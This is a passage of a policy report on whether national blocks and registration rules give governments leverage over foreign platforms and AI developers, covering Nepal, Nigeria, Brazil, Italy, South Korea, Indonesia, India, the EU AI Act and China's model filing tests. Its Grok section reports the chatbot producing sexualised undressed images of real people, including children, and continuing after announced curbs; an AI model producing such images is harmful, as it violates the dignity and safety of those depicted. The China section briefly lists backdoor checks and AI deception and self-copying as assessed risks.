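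### The block and the uprising

Nepal's cabinet decided on 25 August 2025 to give platforms seven days to register, and the ministry published the notice three days later. On 4 September the ministry ordered network operators to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, Messenger, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube, X, LinkedIn, Reddit, Discord and Signal. The Internet Society lists five services that had registered: TikTok, Viber, Nimbuzz, WeTalk and Poppo Live. Telegram, which the government had blocked separately in July, was still applying.

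The block prompted a few companies to act. Hamro Patro, a Nepali app, applied to register within a day. Setopati reported that X's Singapore office emailed to ask which documents it needed, and that a Meta representative asked the same question on the evening of the ban. The ministry's order allowed access to return once a platform began registering, according to CPJ's *Nepal orders ban on major social media platforms* (2025). But by 7 September, only Hamro Patro and another local firm had joined the register, according to Ekantipur's *The government has once again asked the social network ”platforms* (2025).

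The ban's harm to Nepal came faster. Facebook alone had about 13.5 million active users in a country of just under 30 million people. Ncell said that social media made up half its internet traffic and that sales of calls and texts could not replace the lost income. The state also hurt its own business, since it owns Ncell's competitor, Nepal Telecom. Online sellers moved to TikTok and Viber just before the biggest festival season of the year. Opposition parties and some leaders of the ruling parties condemned the ban. Ekantipur's *Supreme Court dismisses ten writs related to social media at once* (2025) reported that the court turned away ten petitions against it.

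On 8 September police opened fire on young protesters in Kathmandu, and at least 19 people died that day. The cabinet agreed that evening to lift the ban, and the platforms returned on 9 September after five days and six hours. But the violence got worse. Crowds set fire to parliament, the Supreme Court and the main government complex, and Prime Minister KP Sharma Oli resigned. At least 76 people died in the two days, most of them unlawfully killed, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). A later inquiry counted 22 deaths on the first day and 54 on the second, 20 of which it attributed to fire from the security forces, Nepal News reported. Property damage came to an estimated 85 billion rupees, or about $600 million.

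Not all of this can be attributed to the registration rule. The protesters were also demonstrating against corruption, and The News, a Pakistani newspaper, described the ban as the start of an uprising that drew on longstanding anger over economic hardship. The government had already backed down on the social media block when the worst destruction began, so the shootings of 8 September probably did more to bring it down than the block did. Balendra Shah, then mayor of Kathmandu, told the inquiry much the same, although he was a rival of Oli's and later became prime minister.

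The ban gave people who were already angry a common grievance and a date to protest. It also failed to silence them, as the inquiry found that Discord, one of the blocked platforms, was decisive in organising the protests, according to Online Khabar's *Former PM Oli, top officials held accountable in Gen Z protest crackdown*. Nepal's official accounts of these events are disputed. The National Human Rights Commission has called for an investigation of the man who chaired the inquiry. In *Nepal’s Gen-Z Protest and Violence*, Sharma (2026) interprets this call as casting doubt on the inquiry's credibility.

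### What became of the rule

In February 2026 the interim government withdrew a social media bill that Oli's ministers had sent to parliament a year earlier. Dinesh noted in *Government decides to withdraw the social media bill* (2026) that a future government will need to introduce a new bill if it wants such a law. Withdrawing a bill doesn't repeal a directive, so the 2023 rules seem to remain in force. Neither Meta nor the ministry appears to have announced a registration since the ban.

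A later finding supported Meta's legal objection. ThePrint's *Use of lethal force, Oli & Lamichhane under lens* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Human Rights Commission found that the Oli government had violated constitutional protections for free expression by imposing the ban through a directive instead of legislation. The commission wanted a new law that would let prosecutors charge Oli and the ministers responsible for police and communications.

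Nepal is still trying to control online services. In June 2026 it amended its broadcasting rules to make streaming platforms register and obtain permission, which amounts to a full licensing requirement. An Online Khabar headline asked whether Netflix and YouTube would apply. Within weeks, Digo became the first Nepali service to get a licence, for a fee of 10 million rupees (roughly $70,000), Online Khabar reported. In September the communications minister told parliament that the government would check facts on social media, according to Online Khabar.

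Another block on Facebook looks unlikely for now. Shah, prime minister since March 2026, speaks to the public mainly through the platform, according to *Balendra Shah’s Facebook page used to hold power to account* (The Kathmandu Post, 2026). Nepal's president has also become wary of rules made without parliament. *President clears tourism ordinance, stalls two on press and Gen Z protests* (The Kathmandu Post, 2026) reports that the president held back an ordinance on the Press Council in December because it needed parliamentary scrutiny.

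### Nigeria and Twitter

Nigeria blocked Twitter for 222 days, from 5 June 2021 to 13 January 2022. The dispute began when Twitter deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari threatened separatists in the south-east with a reference to the civil war. The government announced the suspension two days later, and within days the information minister added that Twitter would have to register as a Nigerian company and obtain a licence.

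When the ban ended, the government published a list of what it said Twitter had agreed to. The company would set up a legal entity in Nigeria by the end of March 2022, appoint a country representative and pay Nigerian taxes. It would give officials access to its channel for law-enforcement requests and respect Nigerian law and culture. Twitter said it was pleased to be back and committed to Nigeria, but it did not confirm the list. It does not appear to have opened a Nigerian office before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and cut most of its staff. The claim that Twitter gave in therefore rests largely on the government's account.

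The usual estimate of the ban's cost to Nigeria comes from NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet disruptions. Its online calculator put the loss at about $250,600 an hour, or $1.34 billion over 222 days. The calculator takes the share of national output that depends on the digital economy and scales it by the length of the block and the kind of service affected. Nobody counted actual lost sales, and the method has trouble accounting for people who switched to WhatsApp or Facebook, or who kept using Twitter through a VPN.

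The estimate that Nigeria's Twitter ban caused $1.34 billion in losses is very uncertain. Estimates of the number of Nigerians on Twitter before the ban ranged from about 3 million to nearly 40 million. With the higher number, the loss is about $34 per user, which is believable. With the lower number, it is about $445, more than a third of what the average Nigerian produced during the ban. The ban certainly cost traders and advertisers money, but the $1.34 billion figure is only a rough guide to the scale of the loss and may be too high.

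### Brazil and X

Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X on 30 August 2024. The company had refused orders to suspend accounts that Justice Alexandre de Moraes was investigating for spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. On 17 August it closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new one, and the company did not. A panel of five judges, including Moraes, upheld the block unanimously three days after it began.

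Besides blocking X, the court froze the Brazilian accounts of X and of Starlink, the satellite internet company that Musk also controls, and took about 18 million reais (roughly $3 million) from them to cover fines. The action against Starlink was legally contentious because it is a separate company with other shareholders. Meanwhile, X was losing users to its competitors. Bluesky, a much smaller network, gained more than two million accounts in about a week, most of them Brazilian.

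X complied within weeks. It suspended the accounts, named a representative on 20 September and paid fines totalling 28.6 million reais, a little over $5 million. Moraes let it return on 8 October. The court's published orders record each step, so people could check what happened without relying on the government's account.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Block | Length | Alternatives left open | How it ended |
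|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok in Nepal, 2023–24 | 9 months | Nearly all | ByteDance pledged to comply |
| 26 platforms in Nepal, 2025 | 5 days | TikTok, Viber and a few small services | Government lifted the block |
| Twitter in Nigeria, 2021–22 | 222 days | Nearly all | Government announced terms that Twitter did not confirm |
| X in Brazil, 2024 | 39 days | Nearly all | X complied with the court |

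The three longer blocks each affected a single service. People who lost TikTok or Twitter could still reach their families and customers in other ways, so their governments could keep the blocks in place for months. In one week in 2025, Nepal cut off most of the ways its people talked to each other. This also gave millions of people with little else in common the same complaint.

The size of the market mattered too. X had more than 20 million users in Brazil and a real advertising business there. Nepal's economy produces about $43 billion a year, roughly a quarter of Meta's revenue in 2024, so Meta can't have had much revenue to lose there. But it did have reason to fear a precedent that larger countries might follow.

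Brazil's judges could also hold out longer than Nepal's ministers because they did not depend on a coalition in parliament and their orders rested on an existing court case with money at stake. These explanations all fit, but four cases are too few to show which matters most. Nigeria kept its block in place for seven months even though it had neither a court order nor much money to seize.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a market state to enforce a safety licence. A fair licence would cover every frontier developer. If one refused, the state could block it with little disruption, since its users could move to a licensed competitor. If most of them refused together, the state would have to block nearly all the best AI services at once, as Nepal did with social media, and the disruption would grow as offices and hospitals came to rely on them.

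### Google's exit from Chinese search

A company can also leave before anyone blocks it. Google opened a censored search site for mainland China in January 2006. Four years later it disclosed that hackers in China had broken into its systems and targeted the email accounts of human rights activists, and said it would stop censoring results. On 22 March 2010 it began sending mainland users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong.

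Google had around a third of the Chinese search market, behind the local company Baidu, but its chief lawyer called its revenue from China "truly immaterial". China had almost no way to make it keep filtering. But the government could refuse to renew Google's licence to run a website in the country, which was due to expire at the end of June. Google had already given up one product, but it made a small concession to protect the rest of its business in China, where it kept sales and engineering offices. It replaced the automatic redirect with a page where users had to click a link to the Hong Kong site, and the government renewed the licence in July.

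Leaving China ended Google's influence over what Chinese users could find and the Chinese government's influence over Google's search engine. Baidu, which followed the censorship rules, took most of the users, while Google kept improving its search engine in California for everyone else. Google still had some interest in the Chinese market. In 2018, reporters revealed that it was working on a new censored search app, code-named Dragonfly. The company said in 2019 that it had ended the project, which many of its employees had opposed.

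### AI companies that stay away

AI developers decide country by country where to offer their services. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of supported countries, and in 2025 neither list included mainland China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. OpenAI began blocking software developers in unsupported places from using its models in July 2024, and Chinese companies quickly offered to move those customers to their own models. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies with majority ownership from unsupported regions such as China, wherever the companies are based.

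These bans are weak evidence about how companies respond to registration. Anthropic justified its rule by citing the risk that Chinese companies would have to share data or help their country's intelligence services, and American sanctions restrict business with several of the other countries. China separately requires foreign chatbots to go through its own procedures before they open to the public.

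Delayed launches in Europe tell more about how companies respond to regulation:

- Google opened its chatbot Bard (later Gemini) to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not bring it to the European Union until July. Ireland's data protection regulator had said that it had not received enough information about privacy.
- Anthropic brought its Claude chatbot to the EU in May 2024, ten months after its public launch in the United States and Britain.
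- Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its next models able to handle images as well as text from the EU, citing "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".
- OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 without the EU, Britain or Switzerland, and added them about two months later.

Bard is the only case in which a regulator clearly gained something from the delay. The Irish authority said that Google had given users more information and control before the launch, and Google agreed to report back to it after three months. These changes concerned how the service handled personal data in Europe. The delay did not stop Google from training its next model, and people elsewhere kept using the existing one. In the other cases, a company may have delayed its launch because it was short of computing power or still translating its product. Meta also had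 an interest in blaming the rules because it was lobbying to loosen them.

Europe can get changes of this kind because companies want to sell there, but a smaller market has less to offer. Suppose that a country with 1 per cent of a developer's sales demanded dangerous-capability tests before each release, and the developer left. Residents could no longer use the service openly, so they would have less chance to misuse it. But the regulator would lose its contacts inside the company and any right to see test results, while the company trained its next model as planned. If someone in another country used that model to attack computer networks or make a pathogen, the damage could still reach the first country.

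A developer would lose more by leaving if several countries set the same conditions together, provided that none of them relaxed its conditions to attract the developer. The developer's home state has much more leverage. A developer can leave a foreign market by removing the country from a list on its website, but to leave its home state it would have to move its researchers and find data centres elsewhere, and the government could forbid it to take the model abroad.

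## What blocks have changed in AI services

Several market states have already cut off an AI service, and most got the provider to change something before the service returned. The best-documented cases involve ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI available on X and separately.

| Service and country | Legal ground | How access ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
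| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | EU data protection law | OpenAI shut out Italian users itself | About 4 weeks |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | EU data protection law | App left the Italian stores, but the website still worked on the day of the order | No end date |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Korean data protection law | New downloads stopped, but existing users kept access | 72 days |
| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | Ministerial Regulation 5 | Government block | About 3 weeks |
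| Grok in Malaysia, 2026 | Communications law on obscene content | Government block | 12 days |

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and parts of payment card details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Besides citing the leak, the Garante said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it, produced false statements about real people and did not check users' ages.

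The Garante addressed its order to OpenAI, not to network operators, and OpenAI blocked Italian users itself, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Some Italians kept using ChatGPT through VPNs. OpenAI's legal risk extended beyond Italy, because the same law applies across the EU and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. European regulators soon set up a joint task force, according to *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* (Privacy Laws & Business).

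The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine demands as terms for ending the ban. OpenAI had to meet seven by 30 April, including a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data, a way to object to that use, a way to correct or delete false statements, and a page asking users their age. The other two were a proper age-verification system and a public information campaign in the Italian media.

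On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven demands, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. Users got a fuller privacy notice and forms for objecting and requesting deletion, and they were asked for their date of birth. But OpenAI had no tool for correcting the model's output about people. It told the Garante it was still researching the problem, and it directed people to the deletion form or an email address.

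The Garante kept checking for another year and a half, mostly by letter. OpenAI chose an outside company, Yoti, to verify users' ages. One of Yoti's methods estimates age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years. For the campaign, OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two papers, although the order required it to agree the content with the Garante first.

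The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) fined OpenAI €15 million, including €5.68 million for the failed campaign and only €320,000 for not notifying the Garante of the leak. The Garante gave OpenAI credit for its new notices and age questions, and for limiting the personal data used in training, but found that the problem of false statements was far from solved. OpenAI had fixed much of what it could fix with notices and forms, but the complaint that most directly concerned the model's behaviour persisted for at least 18 months after the block ended.

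The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision, including the fine, on 18 March 2026. In February 2024 Ireland's data protection authority had recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base, and the GDPR lets the authority in that country lead cross-border cases. The Garante had therefore passed the unsolved accuracy problem to Ireland, but argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before the recognition. The judge held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision when OpenAI acquired its EU base.

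OpenAI never had to pay the fine, because the court had suspended it in 2025 in return for a guarantee covering the full amount. The later ruling settled only which authority could decide the case and left open whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) therefore overstates the ruling when it describes it as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. The case also did not concern the 2023 ban. Still, the ruling means that a company can take an unfinished case away from one country's regulator by opening an office in another EU country.

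### DeepSeek before two regulators

DeepSeek became popular around the world in January 2025, and the Garante wrote to it on the 28th. The company replied a day later that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante found that people in Italy could still use the website, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing their data.

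The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) criticises DeepSeek for an incomplete privacy policy available only in English, for storing data in China without the required safeguards, and for having no representative in the EU. Unlike the ChatGPT order of April 2023, it doesn't list steps that would let the service return. It threatens fines and criminal penalties, but the two companies it names are in China, where Italy has little means of enforcing them. DeepSeek's only visible concession was removing the app, which it did before the order.

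South Korea got DeepSeek to change much more. On 15 February, new downloads of DeepSeek's app stopped there, but the website and installed apps kept working, according to The Asia Business Daily. *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (Lee, 2025) calls the suspension self-imposed. The country's privacy commission was already investigating, so DeepSeek was probably trying to avoid harsher action.

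DeepSeek changed its service during the investigation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that the company let users opt out of having their data used for training from 17 March and submitted a new privacy policy on 28 March. On 10 April it stopped sending users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It also added age checks and fixed several security weaknesses.

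The commission published its findings on 24 April. It recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent abroad, establish a legal basis for future transfers and publish its privacy policy in Korean. DeepSeek could have refused, but once it accepted, the recommendation had the force of a binding order. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

The commission allowed downloads of the app to resume before it knew whether DeepSeek had deleted the prompts. An official said the commission could confirm the deletion only after seeing the relevant documents, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. DeepSeek had 60 days to report on its progress, and the commission planned at least two follow-up reviews. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded in November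 2025, at the final of a competition for good administrative practice. The entry is too brief to show whether anyone confirmed the deletion.

The Korean commission may have done better because it left the service running for existing users and gave DeepSeek a clear way to restore full service. But DeepSeek may have cared more about the Korean market, or worried that accepting the GDPR in Italy would oblige it to follow the law in every EU country. These explanations are hard to separate with only one company and two regulators to compare.

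### Grok and sexual deepfakes

Around the start of 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people, including children, in photographs, and the images spread on the platform. Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards. X's replies dealt mainly with how users could report harmful images. The regulator said the replies failed to address risks from the tool's design, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama.

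Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the government had found Grok lacked effective guardrails against pornographic images of real Indonesians. The government relied on the content rules in Regulation 5. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, Malaysia blocked Grok on 11 January and the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

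These blocks are a better test of safety leverage than Indonesia's registration letters, including the one to OpenAI. X had already registered in Indonesia, so the dispute was about what an AI system would do when a user asked it to harm someone.

X first limited image generation to paying subscribers. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that on 14 January X announced restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people. The blocks may have contributed to this, but X was also under pressure from larger markets. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, had opened a formal investigation two days before the announcement and continued it afterwards (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, which is probably far more than X earns in Indonesia and Malaysia together.

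Both governments restored access based on the company's assurances. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, two days after meeting X's representatives. The regulator said that "X has confirmed that the required security measures have been implemented" (Bernama, *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok*, 2026). The Sun Malaysia noted that the regulator did not specify the measures.

Indonesia began restoring access to Grok on 1 February after X sent the minister a letter. The company promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter policy enforcement and a procedure for responding to incidents. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reports that Alexander Sabar, the official who had handled the registration cases, promised continuous checks and threatened another ban if X broke its promises. The ministry does not appear to have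 published results of those checks.

On 3 February 2026, Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* reported that nine reporters had tested Grok after X announced its restrictions. The chatbot still made sexualised images of people, even when the reporters told it that the people did not consent. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that Grok's public account on X no longer produced as many of these images.

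This helped the people in the pictures, because an image Grok posts publicly can reach millions of strangers. But users could still make such images in the chatbot and share them. X may have set stricter filters in Indonesia and Malaysia than the reporters encountered, though neither government has shown that X did.

### Fixes for one country and changes to a model

OpenAI met most of Italy's demands with notices and forms, and DeepSeek added a Korea-specific section to its privacy policy. Local fixes like these can work because the harm is local. If a service stops sending Koreans' prompts abroad, Koreans are better protected even if nothing changes for users elsewhere.

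Blocking a model's dangerous capabilities only for one country's residents would not stop someone abroad from using it to make a pathogen that spreads across borders. To prevent that, the developer would have to change what the model does everywhere, for example by removing some of its training data or training it to refuse dangerous requests.

No block up to December 2026 appears to have made a provider remove a dangerous capability of this kind, or test for one. The governments had not asked providers to do either, so the cases do not show that providers would have refused. The Grok case comes closest, because the harm was serious and X changed what the system would produce, but the changes were incomplete and dealt with only one kind of image.

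Regulators have sometimes ordered a company to destroy a model. *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that South Korea's privacy commission did this after the payment company Kakao Pay illegally sent customers' data to China. The commission objected to how the company had obtained the data, not to anything dangerous the model could do. A safety regulator could use the same remedy, but it would first need evidence about the model's capabilities.

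That evidence is harder to get. Anyone can check whether a website asks for a date of birth, and nine reporters could test Grok with a set of prompts. But to find out whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, a regulator needs specialists, secure facilities and often a version of the model without its usual filters. The privacy and communications authorities in these cases were not set up for that work.

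### India's permission rule

India briefly asked for approval before release. On 1 March 2024, its technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering Indian users AI models that were "under-tested" or unreliable. Platforms also had to label such models and report within 15 days on what they had done to comply.

The advisory came after a minister accused Google of breaking Indian law over its chatbot Gemini's answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The ministry relied on its existing rules for online platforms, which do not create a system for approving AI models. It gave no test for deciding which models were unreliable and no procedure for granting permission.

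AI founders and investors objected immediately. Within days the minister said the advisory was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to startups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that still required labels but no longer required permission. The permission rule had lasted two weeks, and no company is known to have received permission under it.

Google restricted Gemini's answers about Indian elections that month, but it had done something similar for elections elsewhere, so the advisory may not have been the reason. Either way, the restriction changed political content. A government that wants to approve models for safety needs to define what it is testing for, but India was reacting to an answer that embarrassed its prime minister.

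### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU has written the most detailed rules for foreign developers. A few developers, such as France's Mistral, are based in the EU, but for the leading American and Chinese ones it is a foreign market. Under the 2024 AI Act, a developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before putting a general-purpose model on the market. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose a "systemic risk".

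The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties cover the dangerous capabilities that the blocks did not address. The developer must notify the Commission that its model has reached the threshold, but it does not need approval to release the model, as it would under a licensing system.

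The AI Office can demand documents and test a model, either through the developer's ordinary interface or with deeper access, such as to the source code. If a test gives it serious grounds for concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring one. Since one office supervises these models for the whole EU, a developer cannot shift a case to another country's regulator, as OpenAI did in Italy.

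The duties on developers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission does not appear to have announced restricting, withdrawing or recalling any model.

Before those powers began, the Commission relied on a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers that sign the safety and security part promise to assess risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and to send the AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks. No government got this kind of information from any of the five blocks. But several signatories were already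 testing for these risks under their own policies, so it is hard to tell how much difference the code has made.

If the AI Office does use its powers, an order to reduce a risk could achieve more than a withdrawal, because a withdrawal would affect only Europeans. A developer that had to fix a dangerous capability to keep its European customers might find it cheaper to make the same fix for everyone.

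## How China registers generative AI

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can keep an AI service closed to the public until it is satisfied with how the model behaves. The EU's AI Office has no such power. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed China's full procedure and 955 applications had gone through a lighter one, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Nearly all the companies on the list are based in China.

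### Who has to file

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to any service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, whether through a chat window or an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt.

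A service must file if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The same phrase appears in China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which predate ChatGPT. In practice, the phrase covers ordinary public chatbots and image generators, and sometimes products for business customers, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Its pseudonymous writer, Bit Wise, interviewed Chinese lawyers about the process in 2024.

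The duty to file therefore depends on a service's influence over the public, not on how powerful its model is. A modest essay-writing app may have to file, while a far more capable model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory does not.

### From application to published list

A company usually begins with an algorithm filing, which gives the central CAC the company's name, the algorithm's type and purpose, and a self-assessment. The 2022 rules let companies file up to ten working days after launch, and lawyers told Bit Wise that this filing was largely a formality. A public chatbot then needs a second, much harder filing through the CAC's office in its province. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe the same "dual filing" two years later.

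For the second filing, the company assesses the security of its own service and submits a report, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials test accounts to try the model before its public release. If the officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices run these tests or only forward the documents to Beijing, and some said the CAC pays outside agencies to do the testing.

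Once the national CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list. Apps must then display the name and filing number of the model they use. The CAC does not publish refusals. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some companies may keep retrying for a long time.

The owner of an application that directly calls a model already on the list can register it with the local CAC office instead of making a separate national filing.

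Scholars have disagreed about what to call this system. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported lawyers saying that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The interviews support Sheehan's account, at least for public chatbots. The Interim Measures require a filing but do not mention approval, so the full procedure is de facto licensing, while the lighter route is closer to ordinary registration.

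### What the test measures

The test comes from a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harm to the national image
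- Nine kinds of discrimination
- Five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- Seven violations of other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and health
- Two kinds of poor answer, inaccurate and unhelpful, in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance

The company writes its own questions in every language the service supports and must update them at least once a month. Testers then sample from three banks of questions.

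| What the testers check | Smallest permitted bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers what it should | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

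A developer may not use a training data source if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 items from the filtered data, at least 96 per cent must be clean. The developer also keeps a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and updates it weekly.

To pass, a general model has to answer questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a developer can't make it refuse every question about China. Discussing these subjects in an acceptable way requires more careful training than a blanket refusal does.

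The first check in the table combines political content and ordinary safety in one score. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and 105 of the answers contain a listed risk. Of these, 45 harm the national image and 60 reveal private information or give dangerous health advice. The model scores 89.5 per cent and fails. Its developer could get it to pass by correcting five of the answers that harm the national image and none of the other 60. An outsider who learned that the model had passed could not tell whether it had become safer or only more politically acceptable.

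### Changes since 2024

The numbers in the table are almost unchanged from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003 after TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that issued it. The 2025 version adds detailed instructions for assessors, regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and rules for models that run on a phone or other device.

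The 2025 standard also leaves out several provisions of TC260-003. The earlier document required any company that built on someone else's model to choose one that had completed its filing, and it barred developers from training on information that China blocks. Developers had to assess whether their supply of chips and software was secure. They were also told to pay attention to long-term dangers, including AI that deceives people or copies itself and the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

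The standard's "GB/T" number marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but officials use it in the filing process. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud company and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft it. The companies' involvement probably made the test more practical, and it may also have kept the pass marks within their reach.

### Delays, rewards and penalties

At the end of 2025, the register held 748 fully filed services and 435 applications on the lighter route, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Ten months later, the number of fully filed services had risen by two-thirds and lighter-route applications had more than doubled.

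Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab analysed more than 6,000 filing records up to November 2025. Qian reports in *China's AI Landscape* that review usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for a service that uses an existing one. Five months is a long delay in this industry, but it mostly affects a company's first launch. The register usually lists families of models rather than individual versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1 share one entry. Under the 2025 standard, companies should repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but the public record doesn't show whether officials check the result.

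Companies also have a financial reason to file. Local governments compete for AI businesses, and dozens of cities offer one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $70,000 to $715,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025. Subsidies therefore explain part of the high number of filings. Qian warns against using that number to measure innovation, and it is an equally poor measure of how well threats work.

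A provider that breaks the Interim Measures can get a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, the authorities can suspend the service. In 2024 officials in Chongqing ordered a local company to stop offering access to ChatGPT through a website that had not gone through the assessment and filing.

The CAC also runs nationwide campaigns against AI products that break the rules. The first phase of its 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. A similar phase in 2025 dealt with about 3,500 products. These totals combine unfiled services with other violations, such as harmful content, so they don't show how many companies had not filed as required, but they suggest that many small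 operators stay outside the system until someone finds them.

App stores do some of the enforcement. China's 2023 rules on synthetic media require them to check whether an app has completed its assessment and filing, and to reject or remove it if it hasn't. Shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store. The CAC can therefore supervise a few large companies instead of thousands of small developers, but this does little about services that people reach through a web browser.

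### Foreign models and Apple

The Interim Measures do not ban foreign models outright. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it. Foreign companies can also file for services they run in China, and Qian found that Tesla had done so. But no leading American developer appears to have completed the procedure for its own chatbot, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China.

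Apple had more at stake because it sells so many phones in China. It launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024. Outside China, the features can pass some requests to ChatGPT. In November, a senior Chinese official said that foreign companies would face a long and difficult process unless they worked with local ones.

Apple got approval for Apple Intelligence in July 2026, reportedly with Alibaba and Baidu as partners (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). The regulator had cleared Alibaba's models for the service by mid-October, but Apple had still not launched it in mainland China, nearly two years after its debut (Tate, 2026, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*). In November the filing grew to cover Apple's tablets and laptops, according to a headline on Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案*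 (2026).

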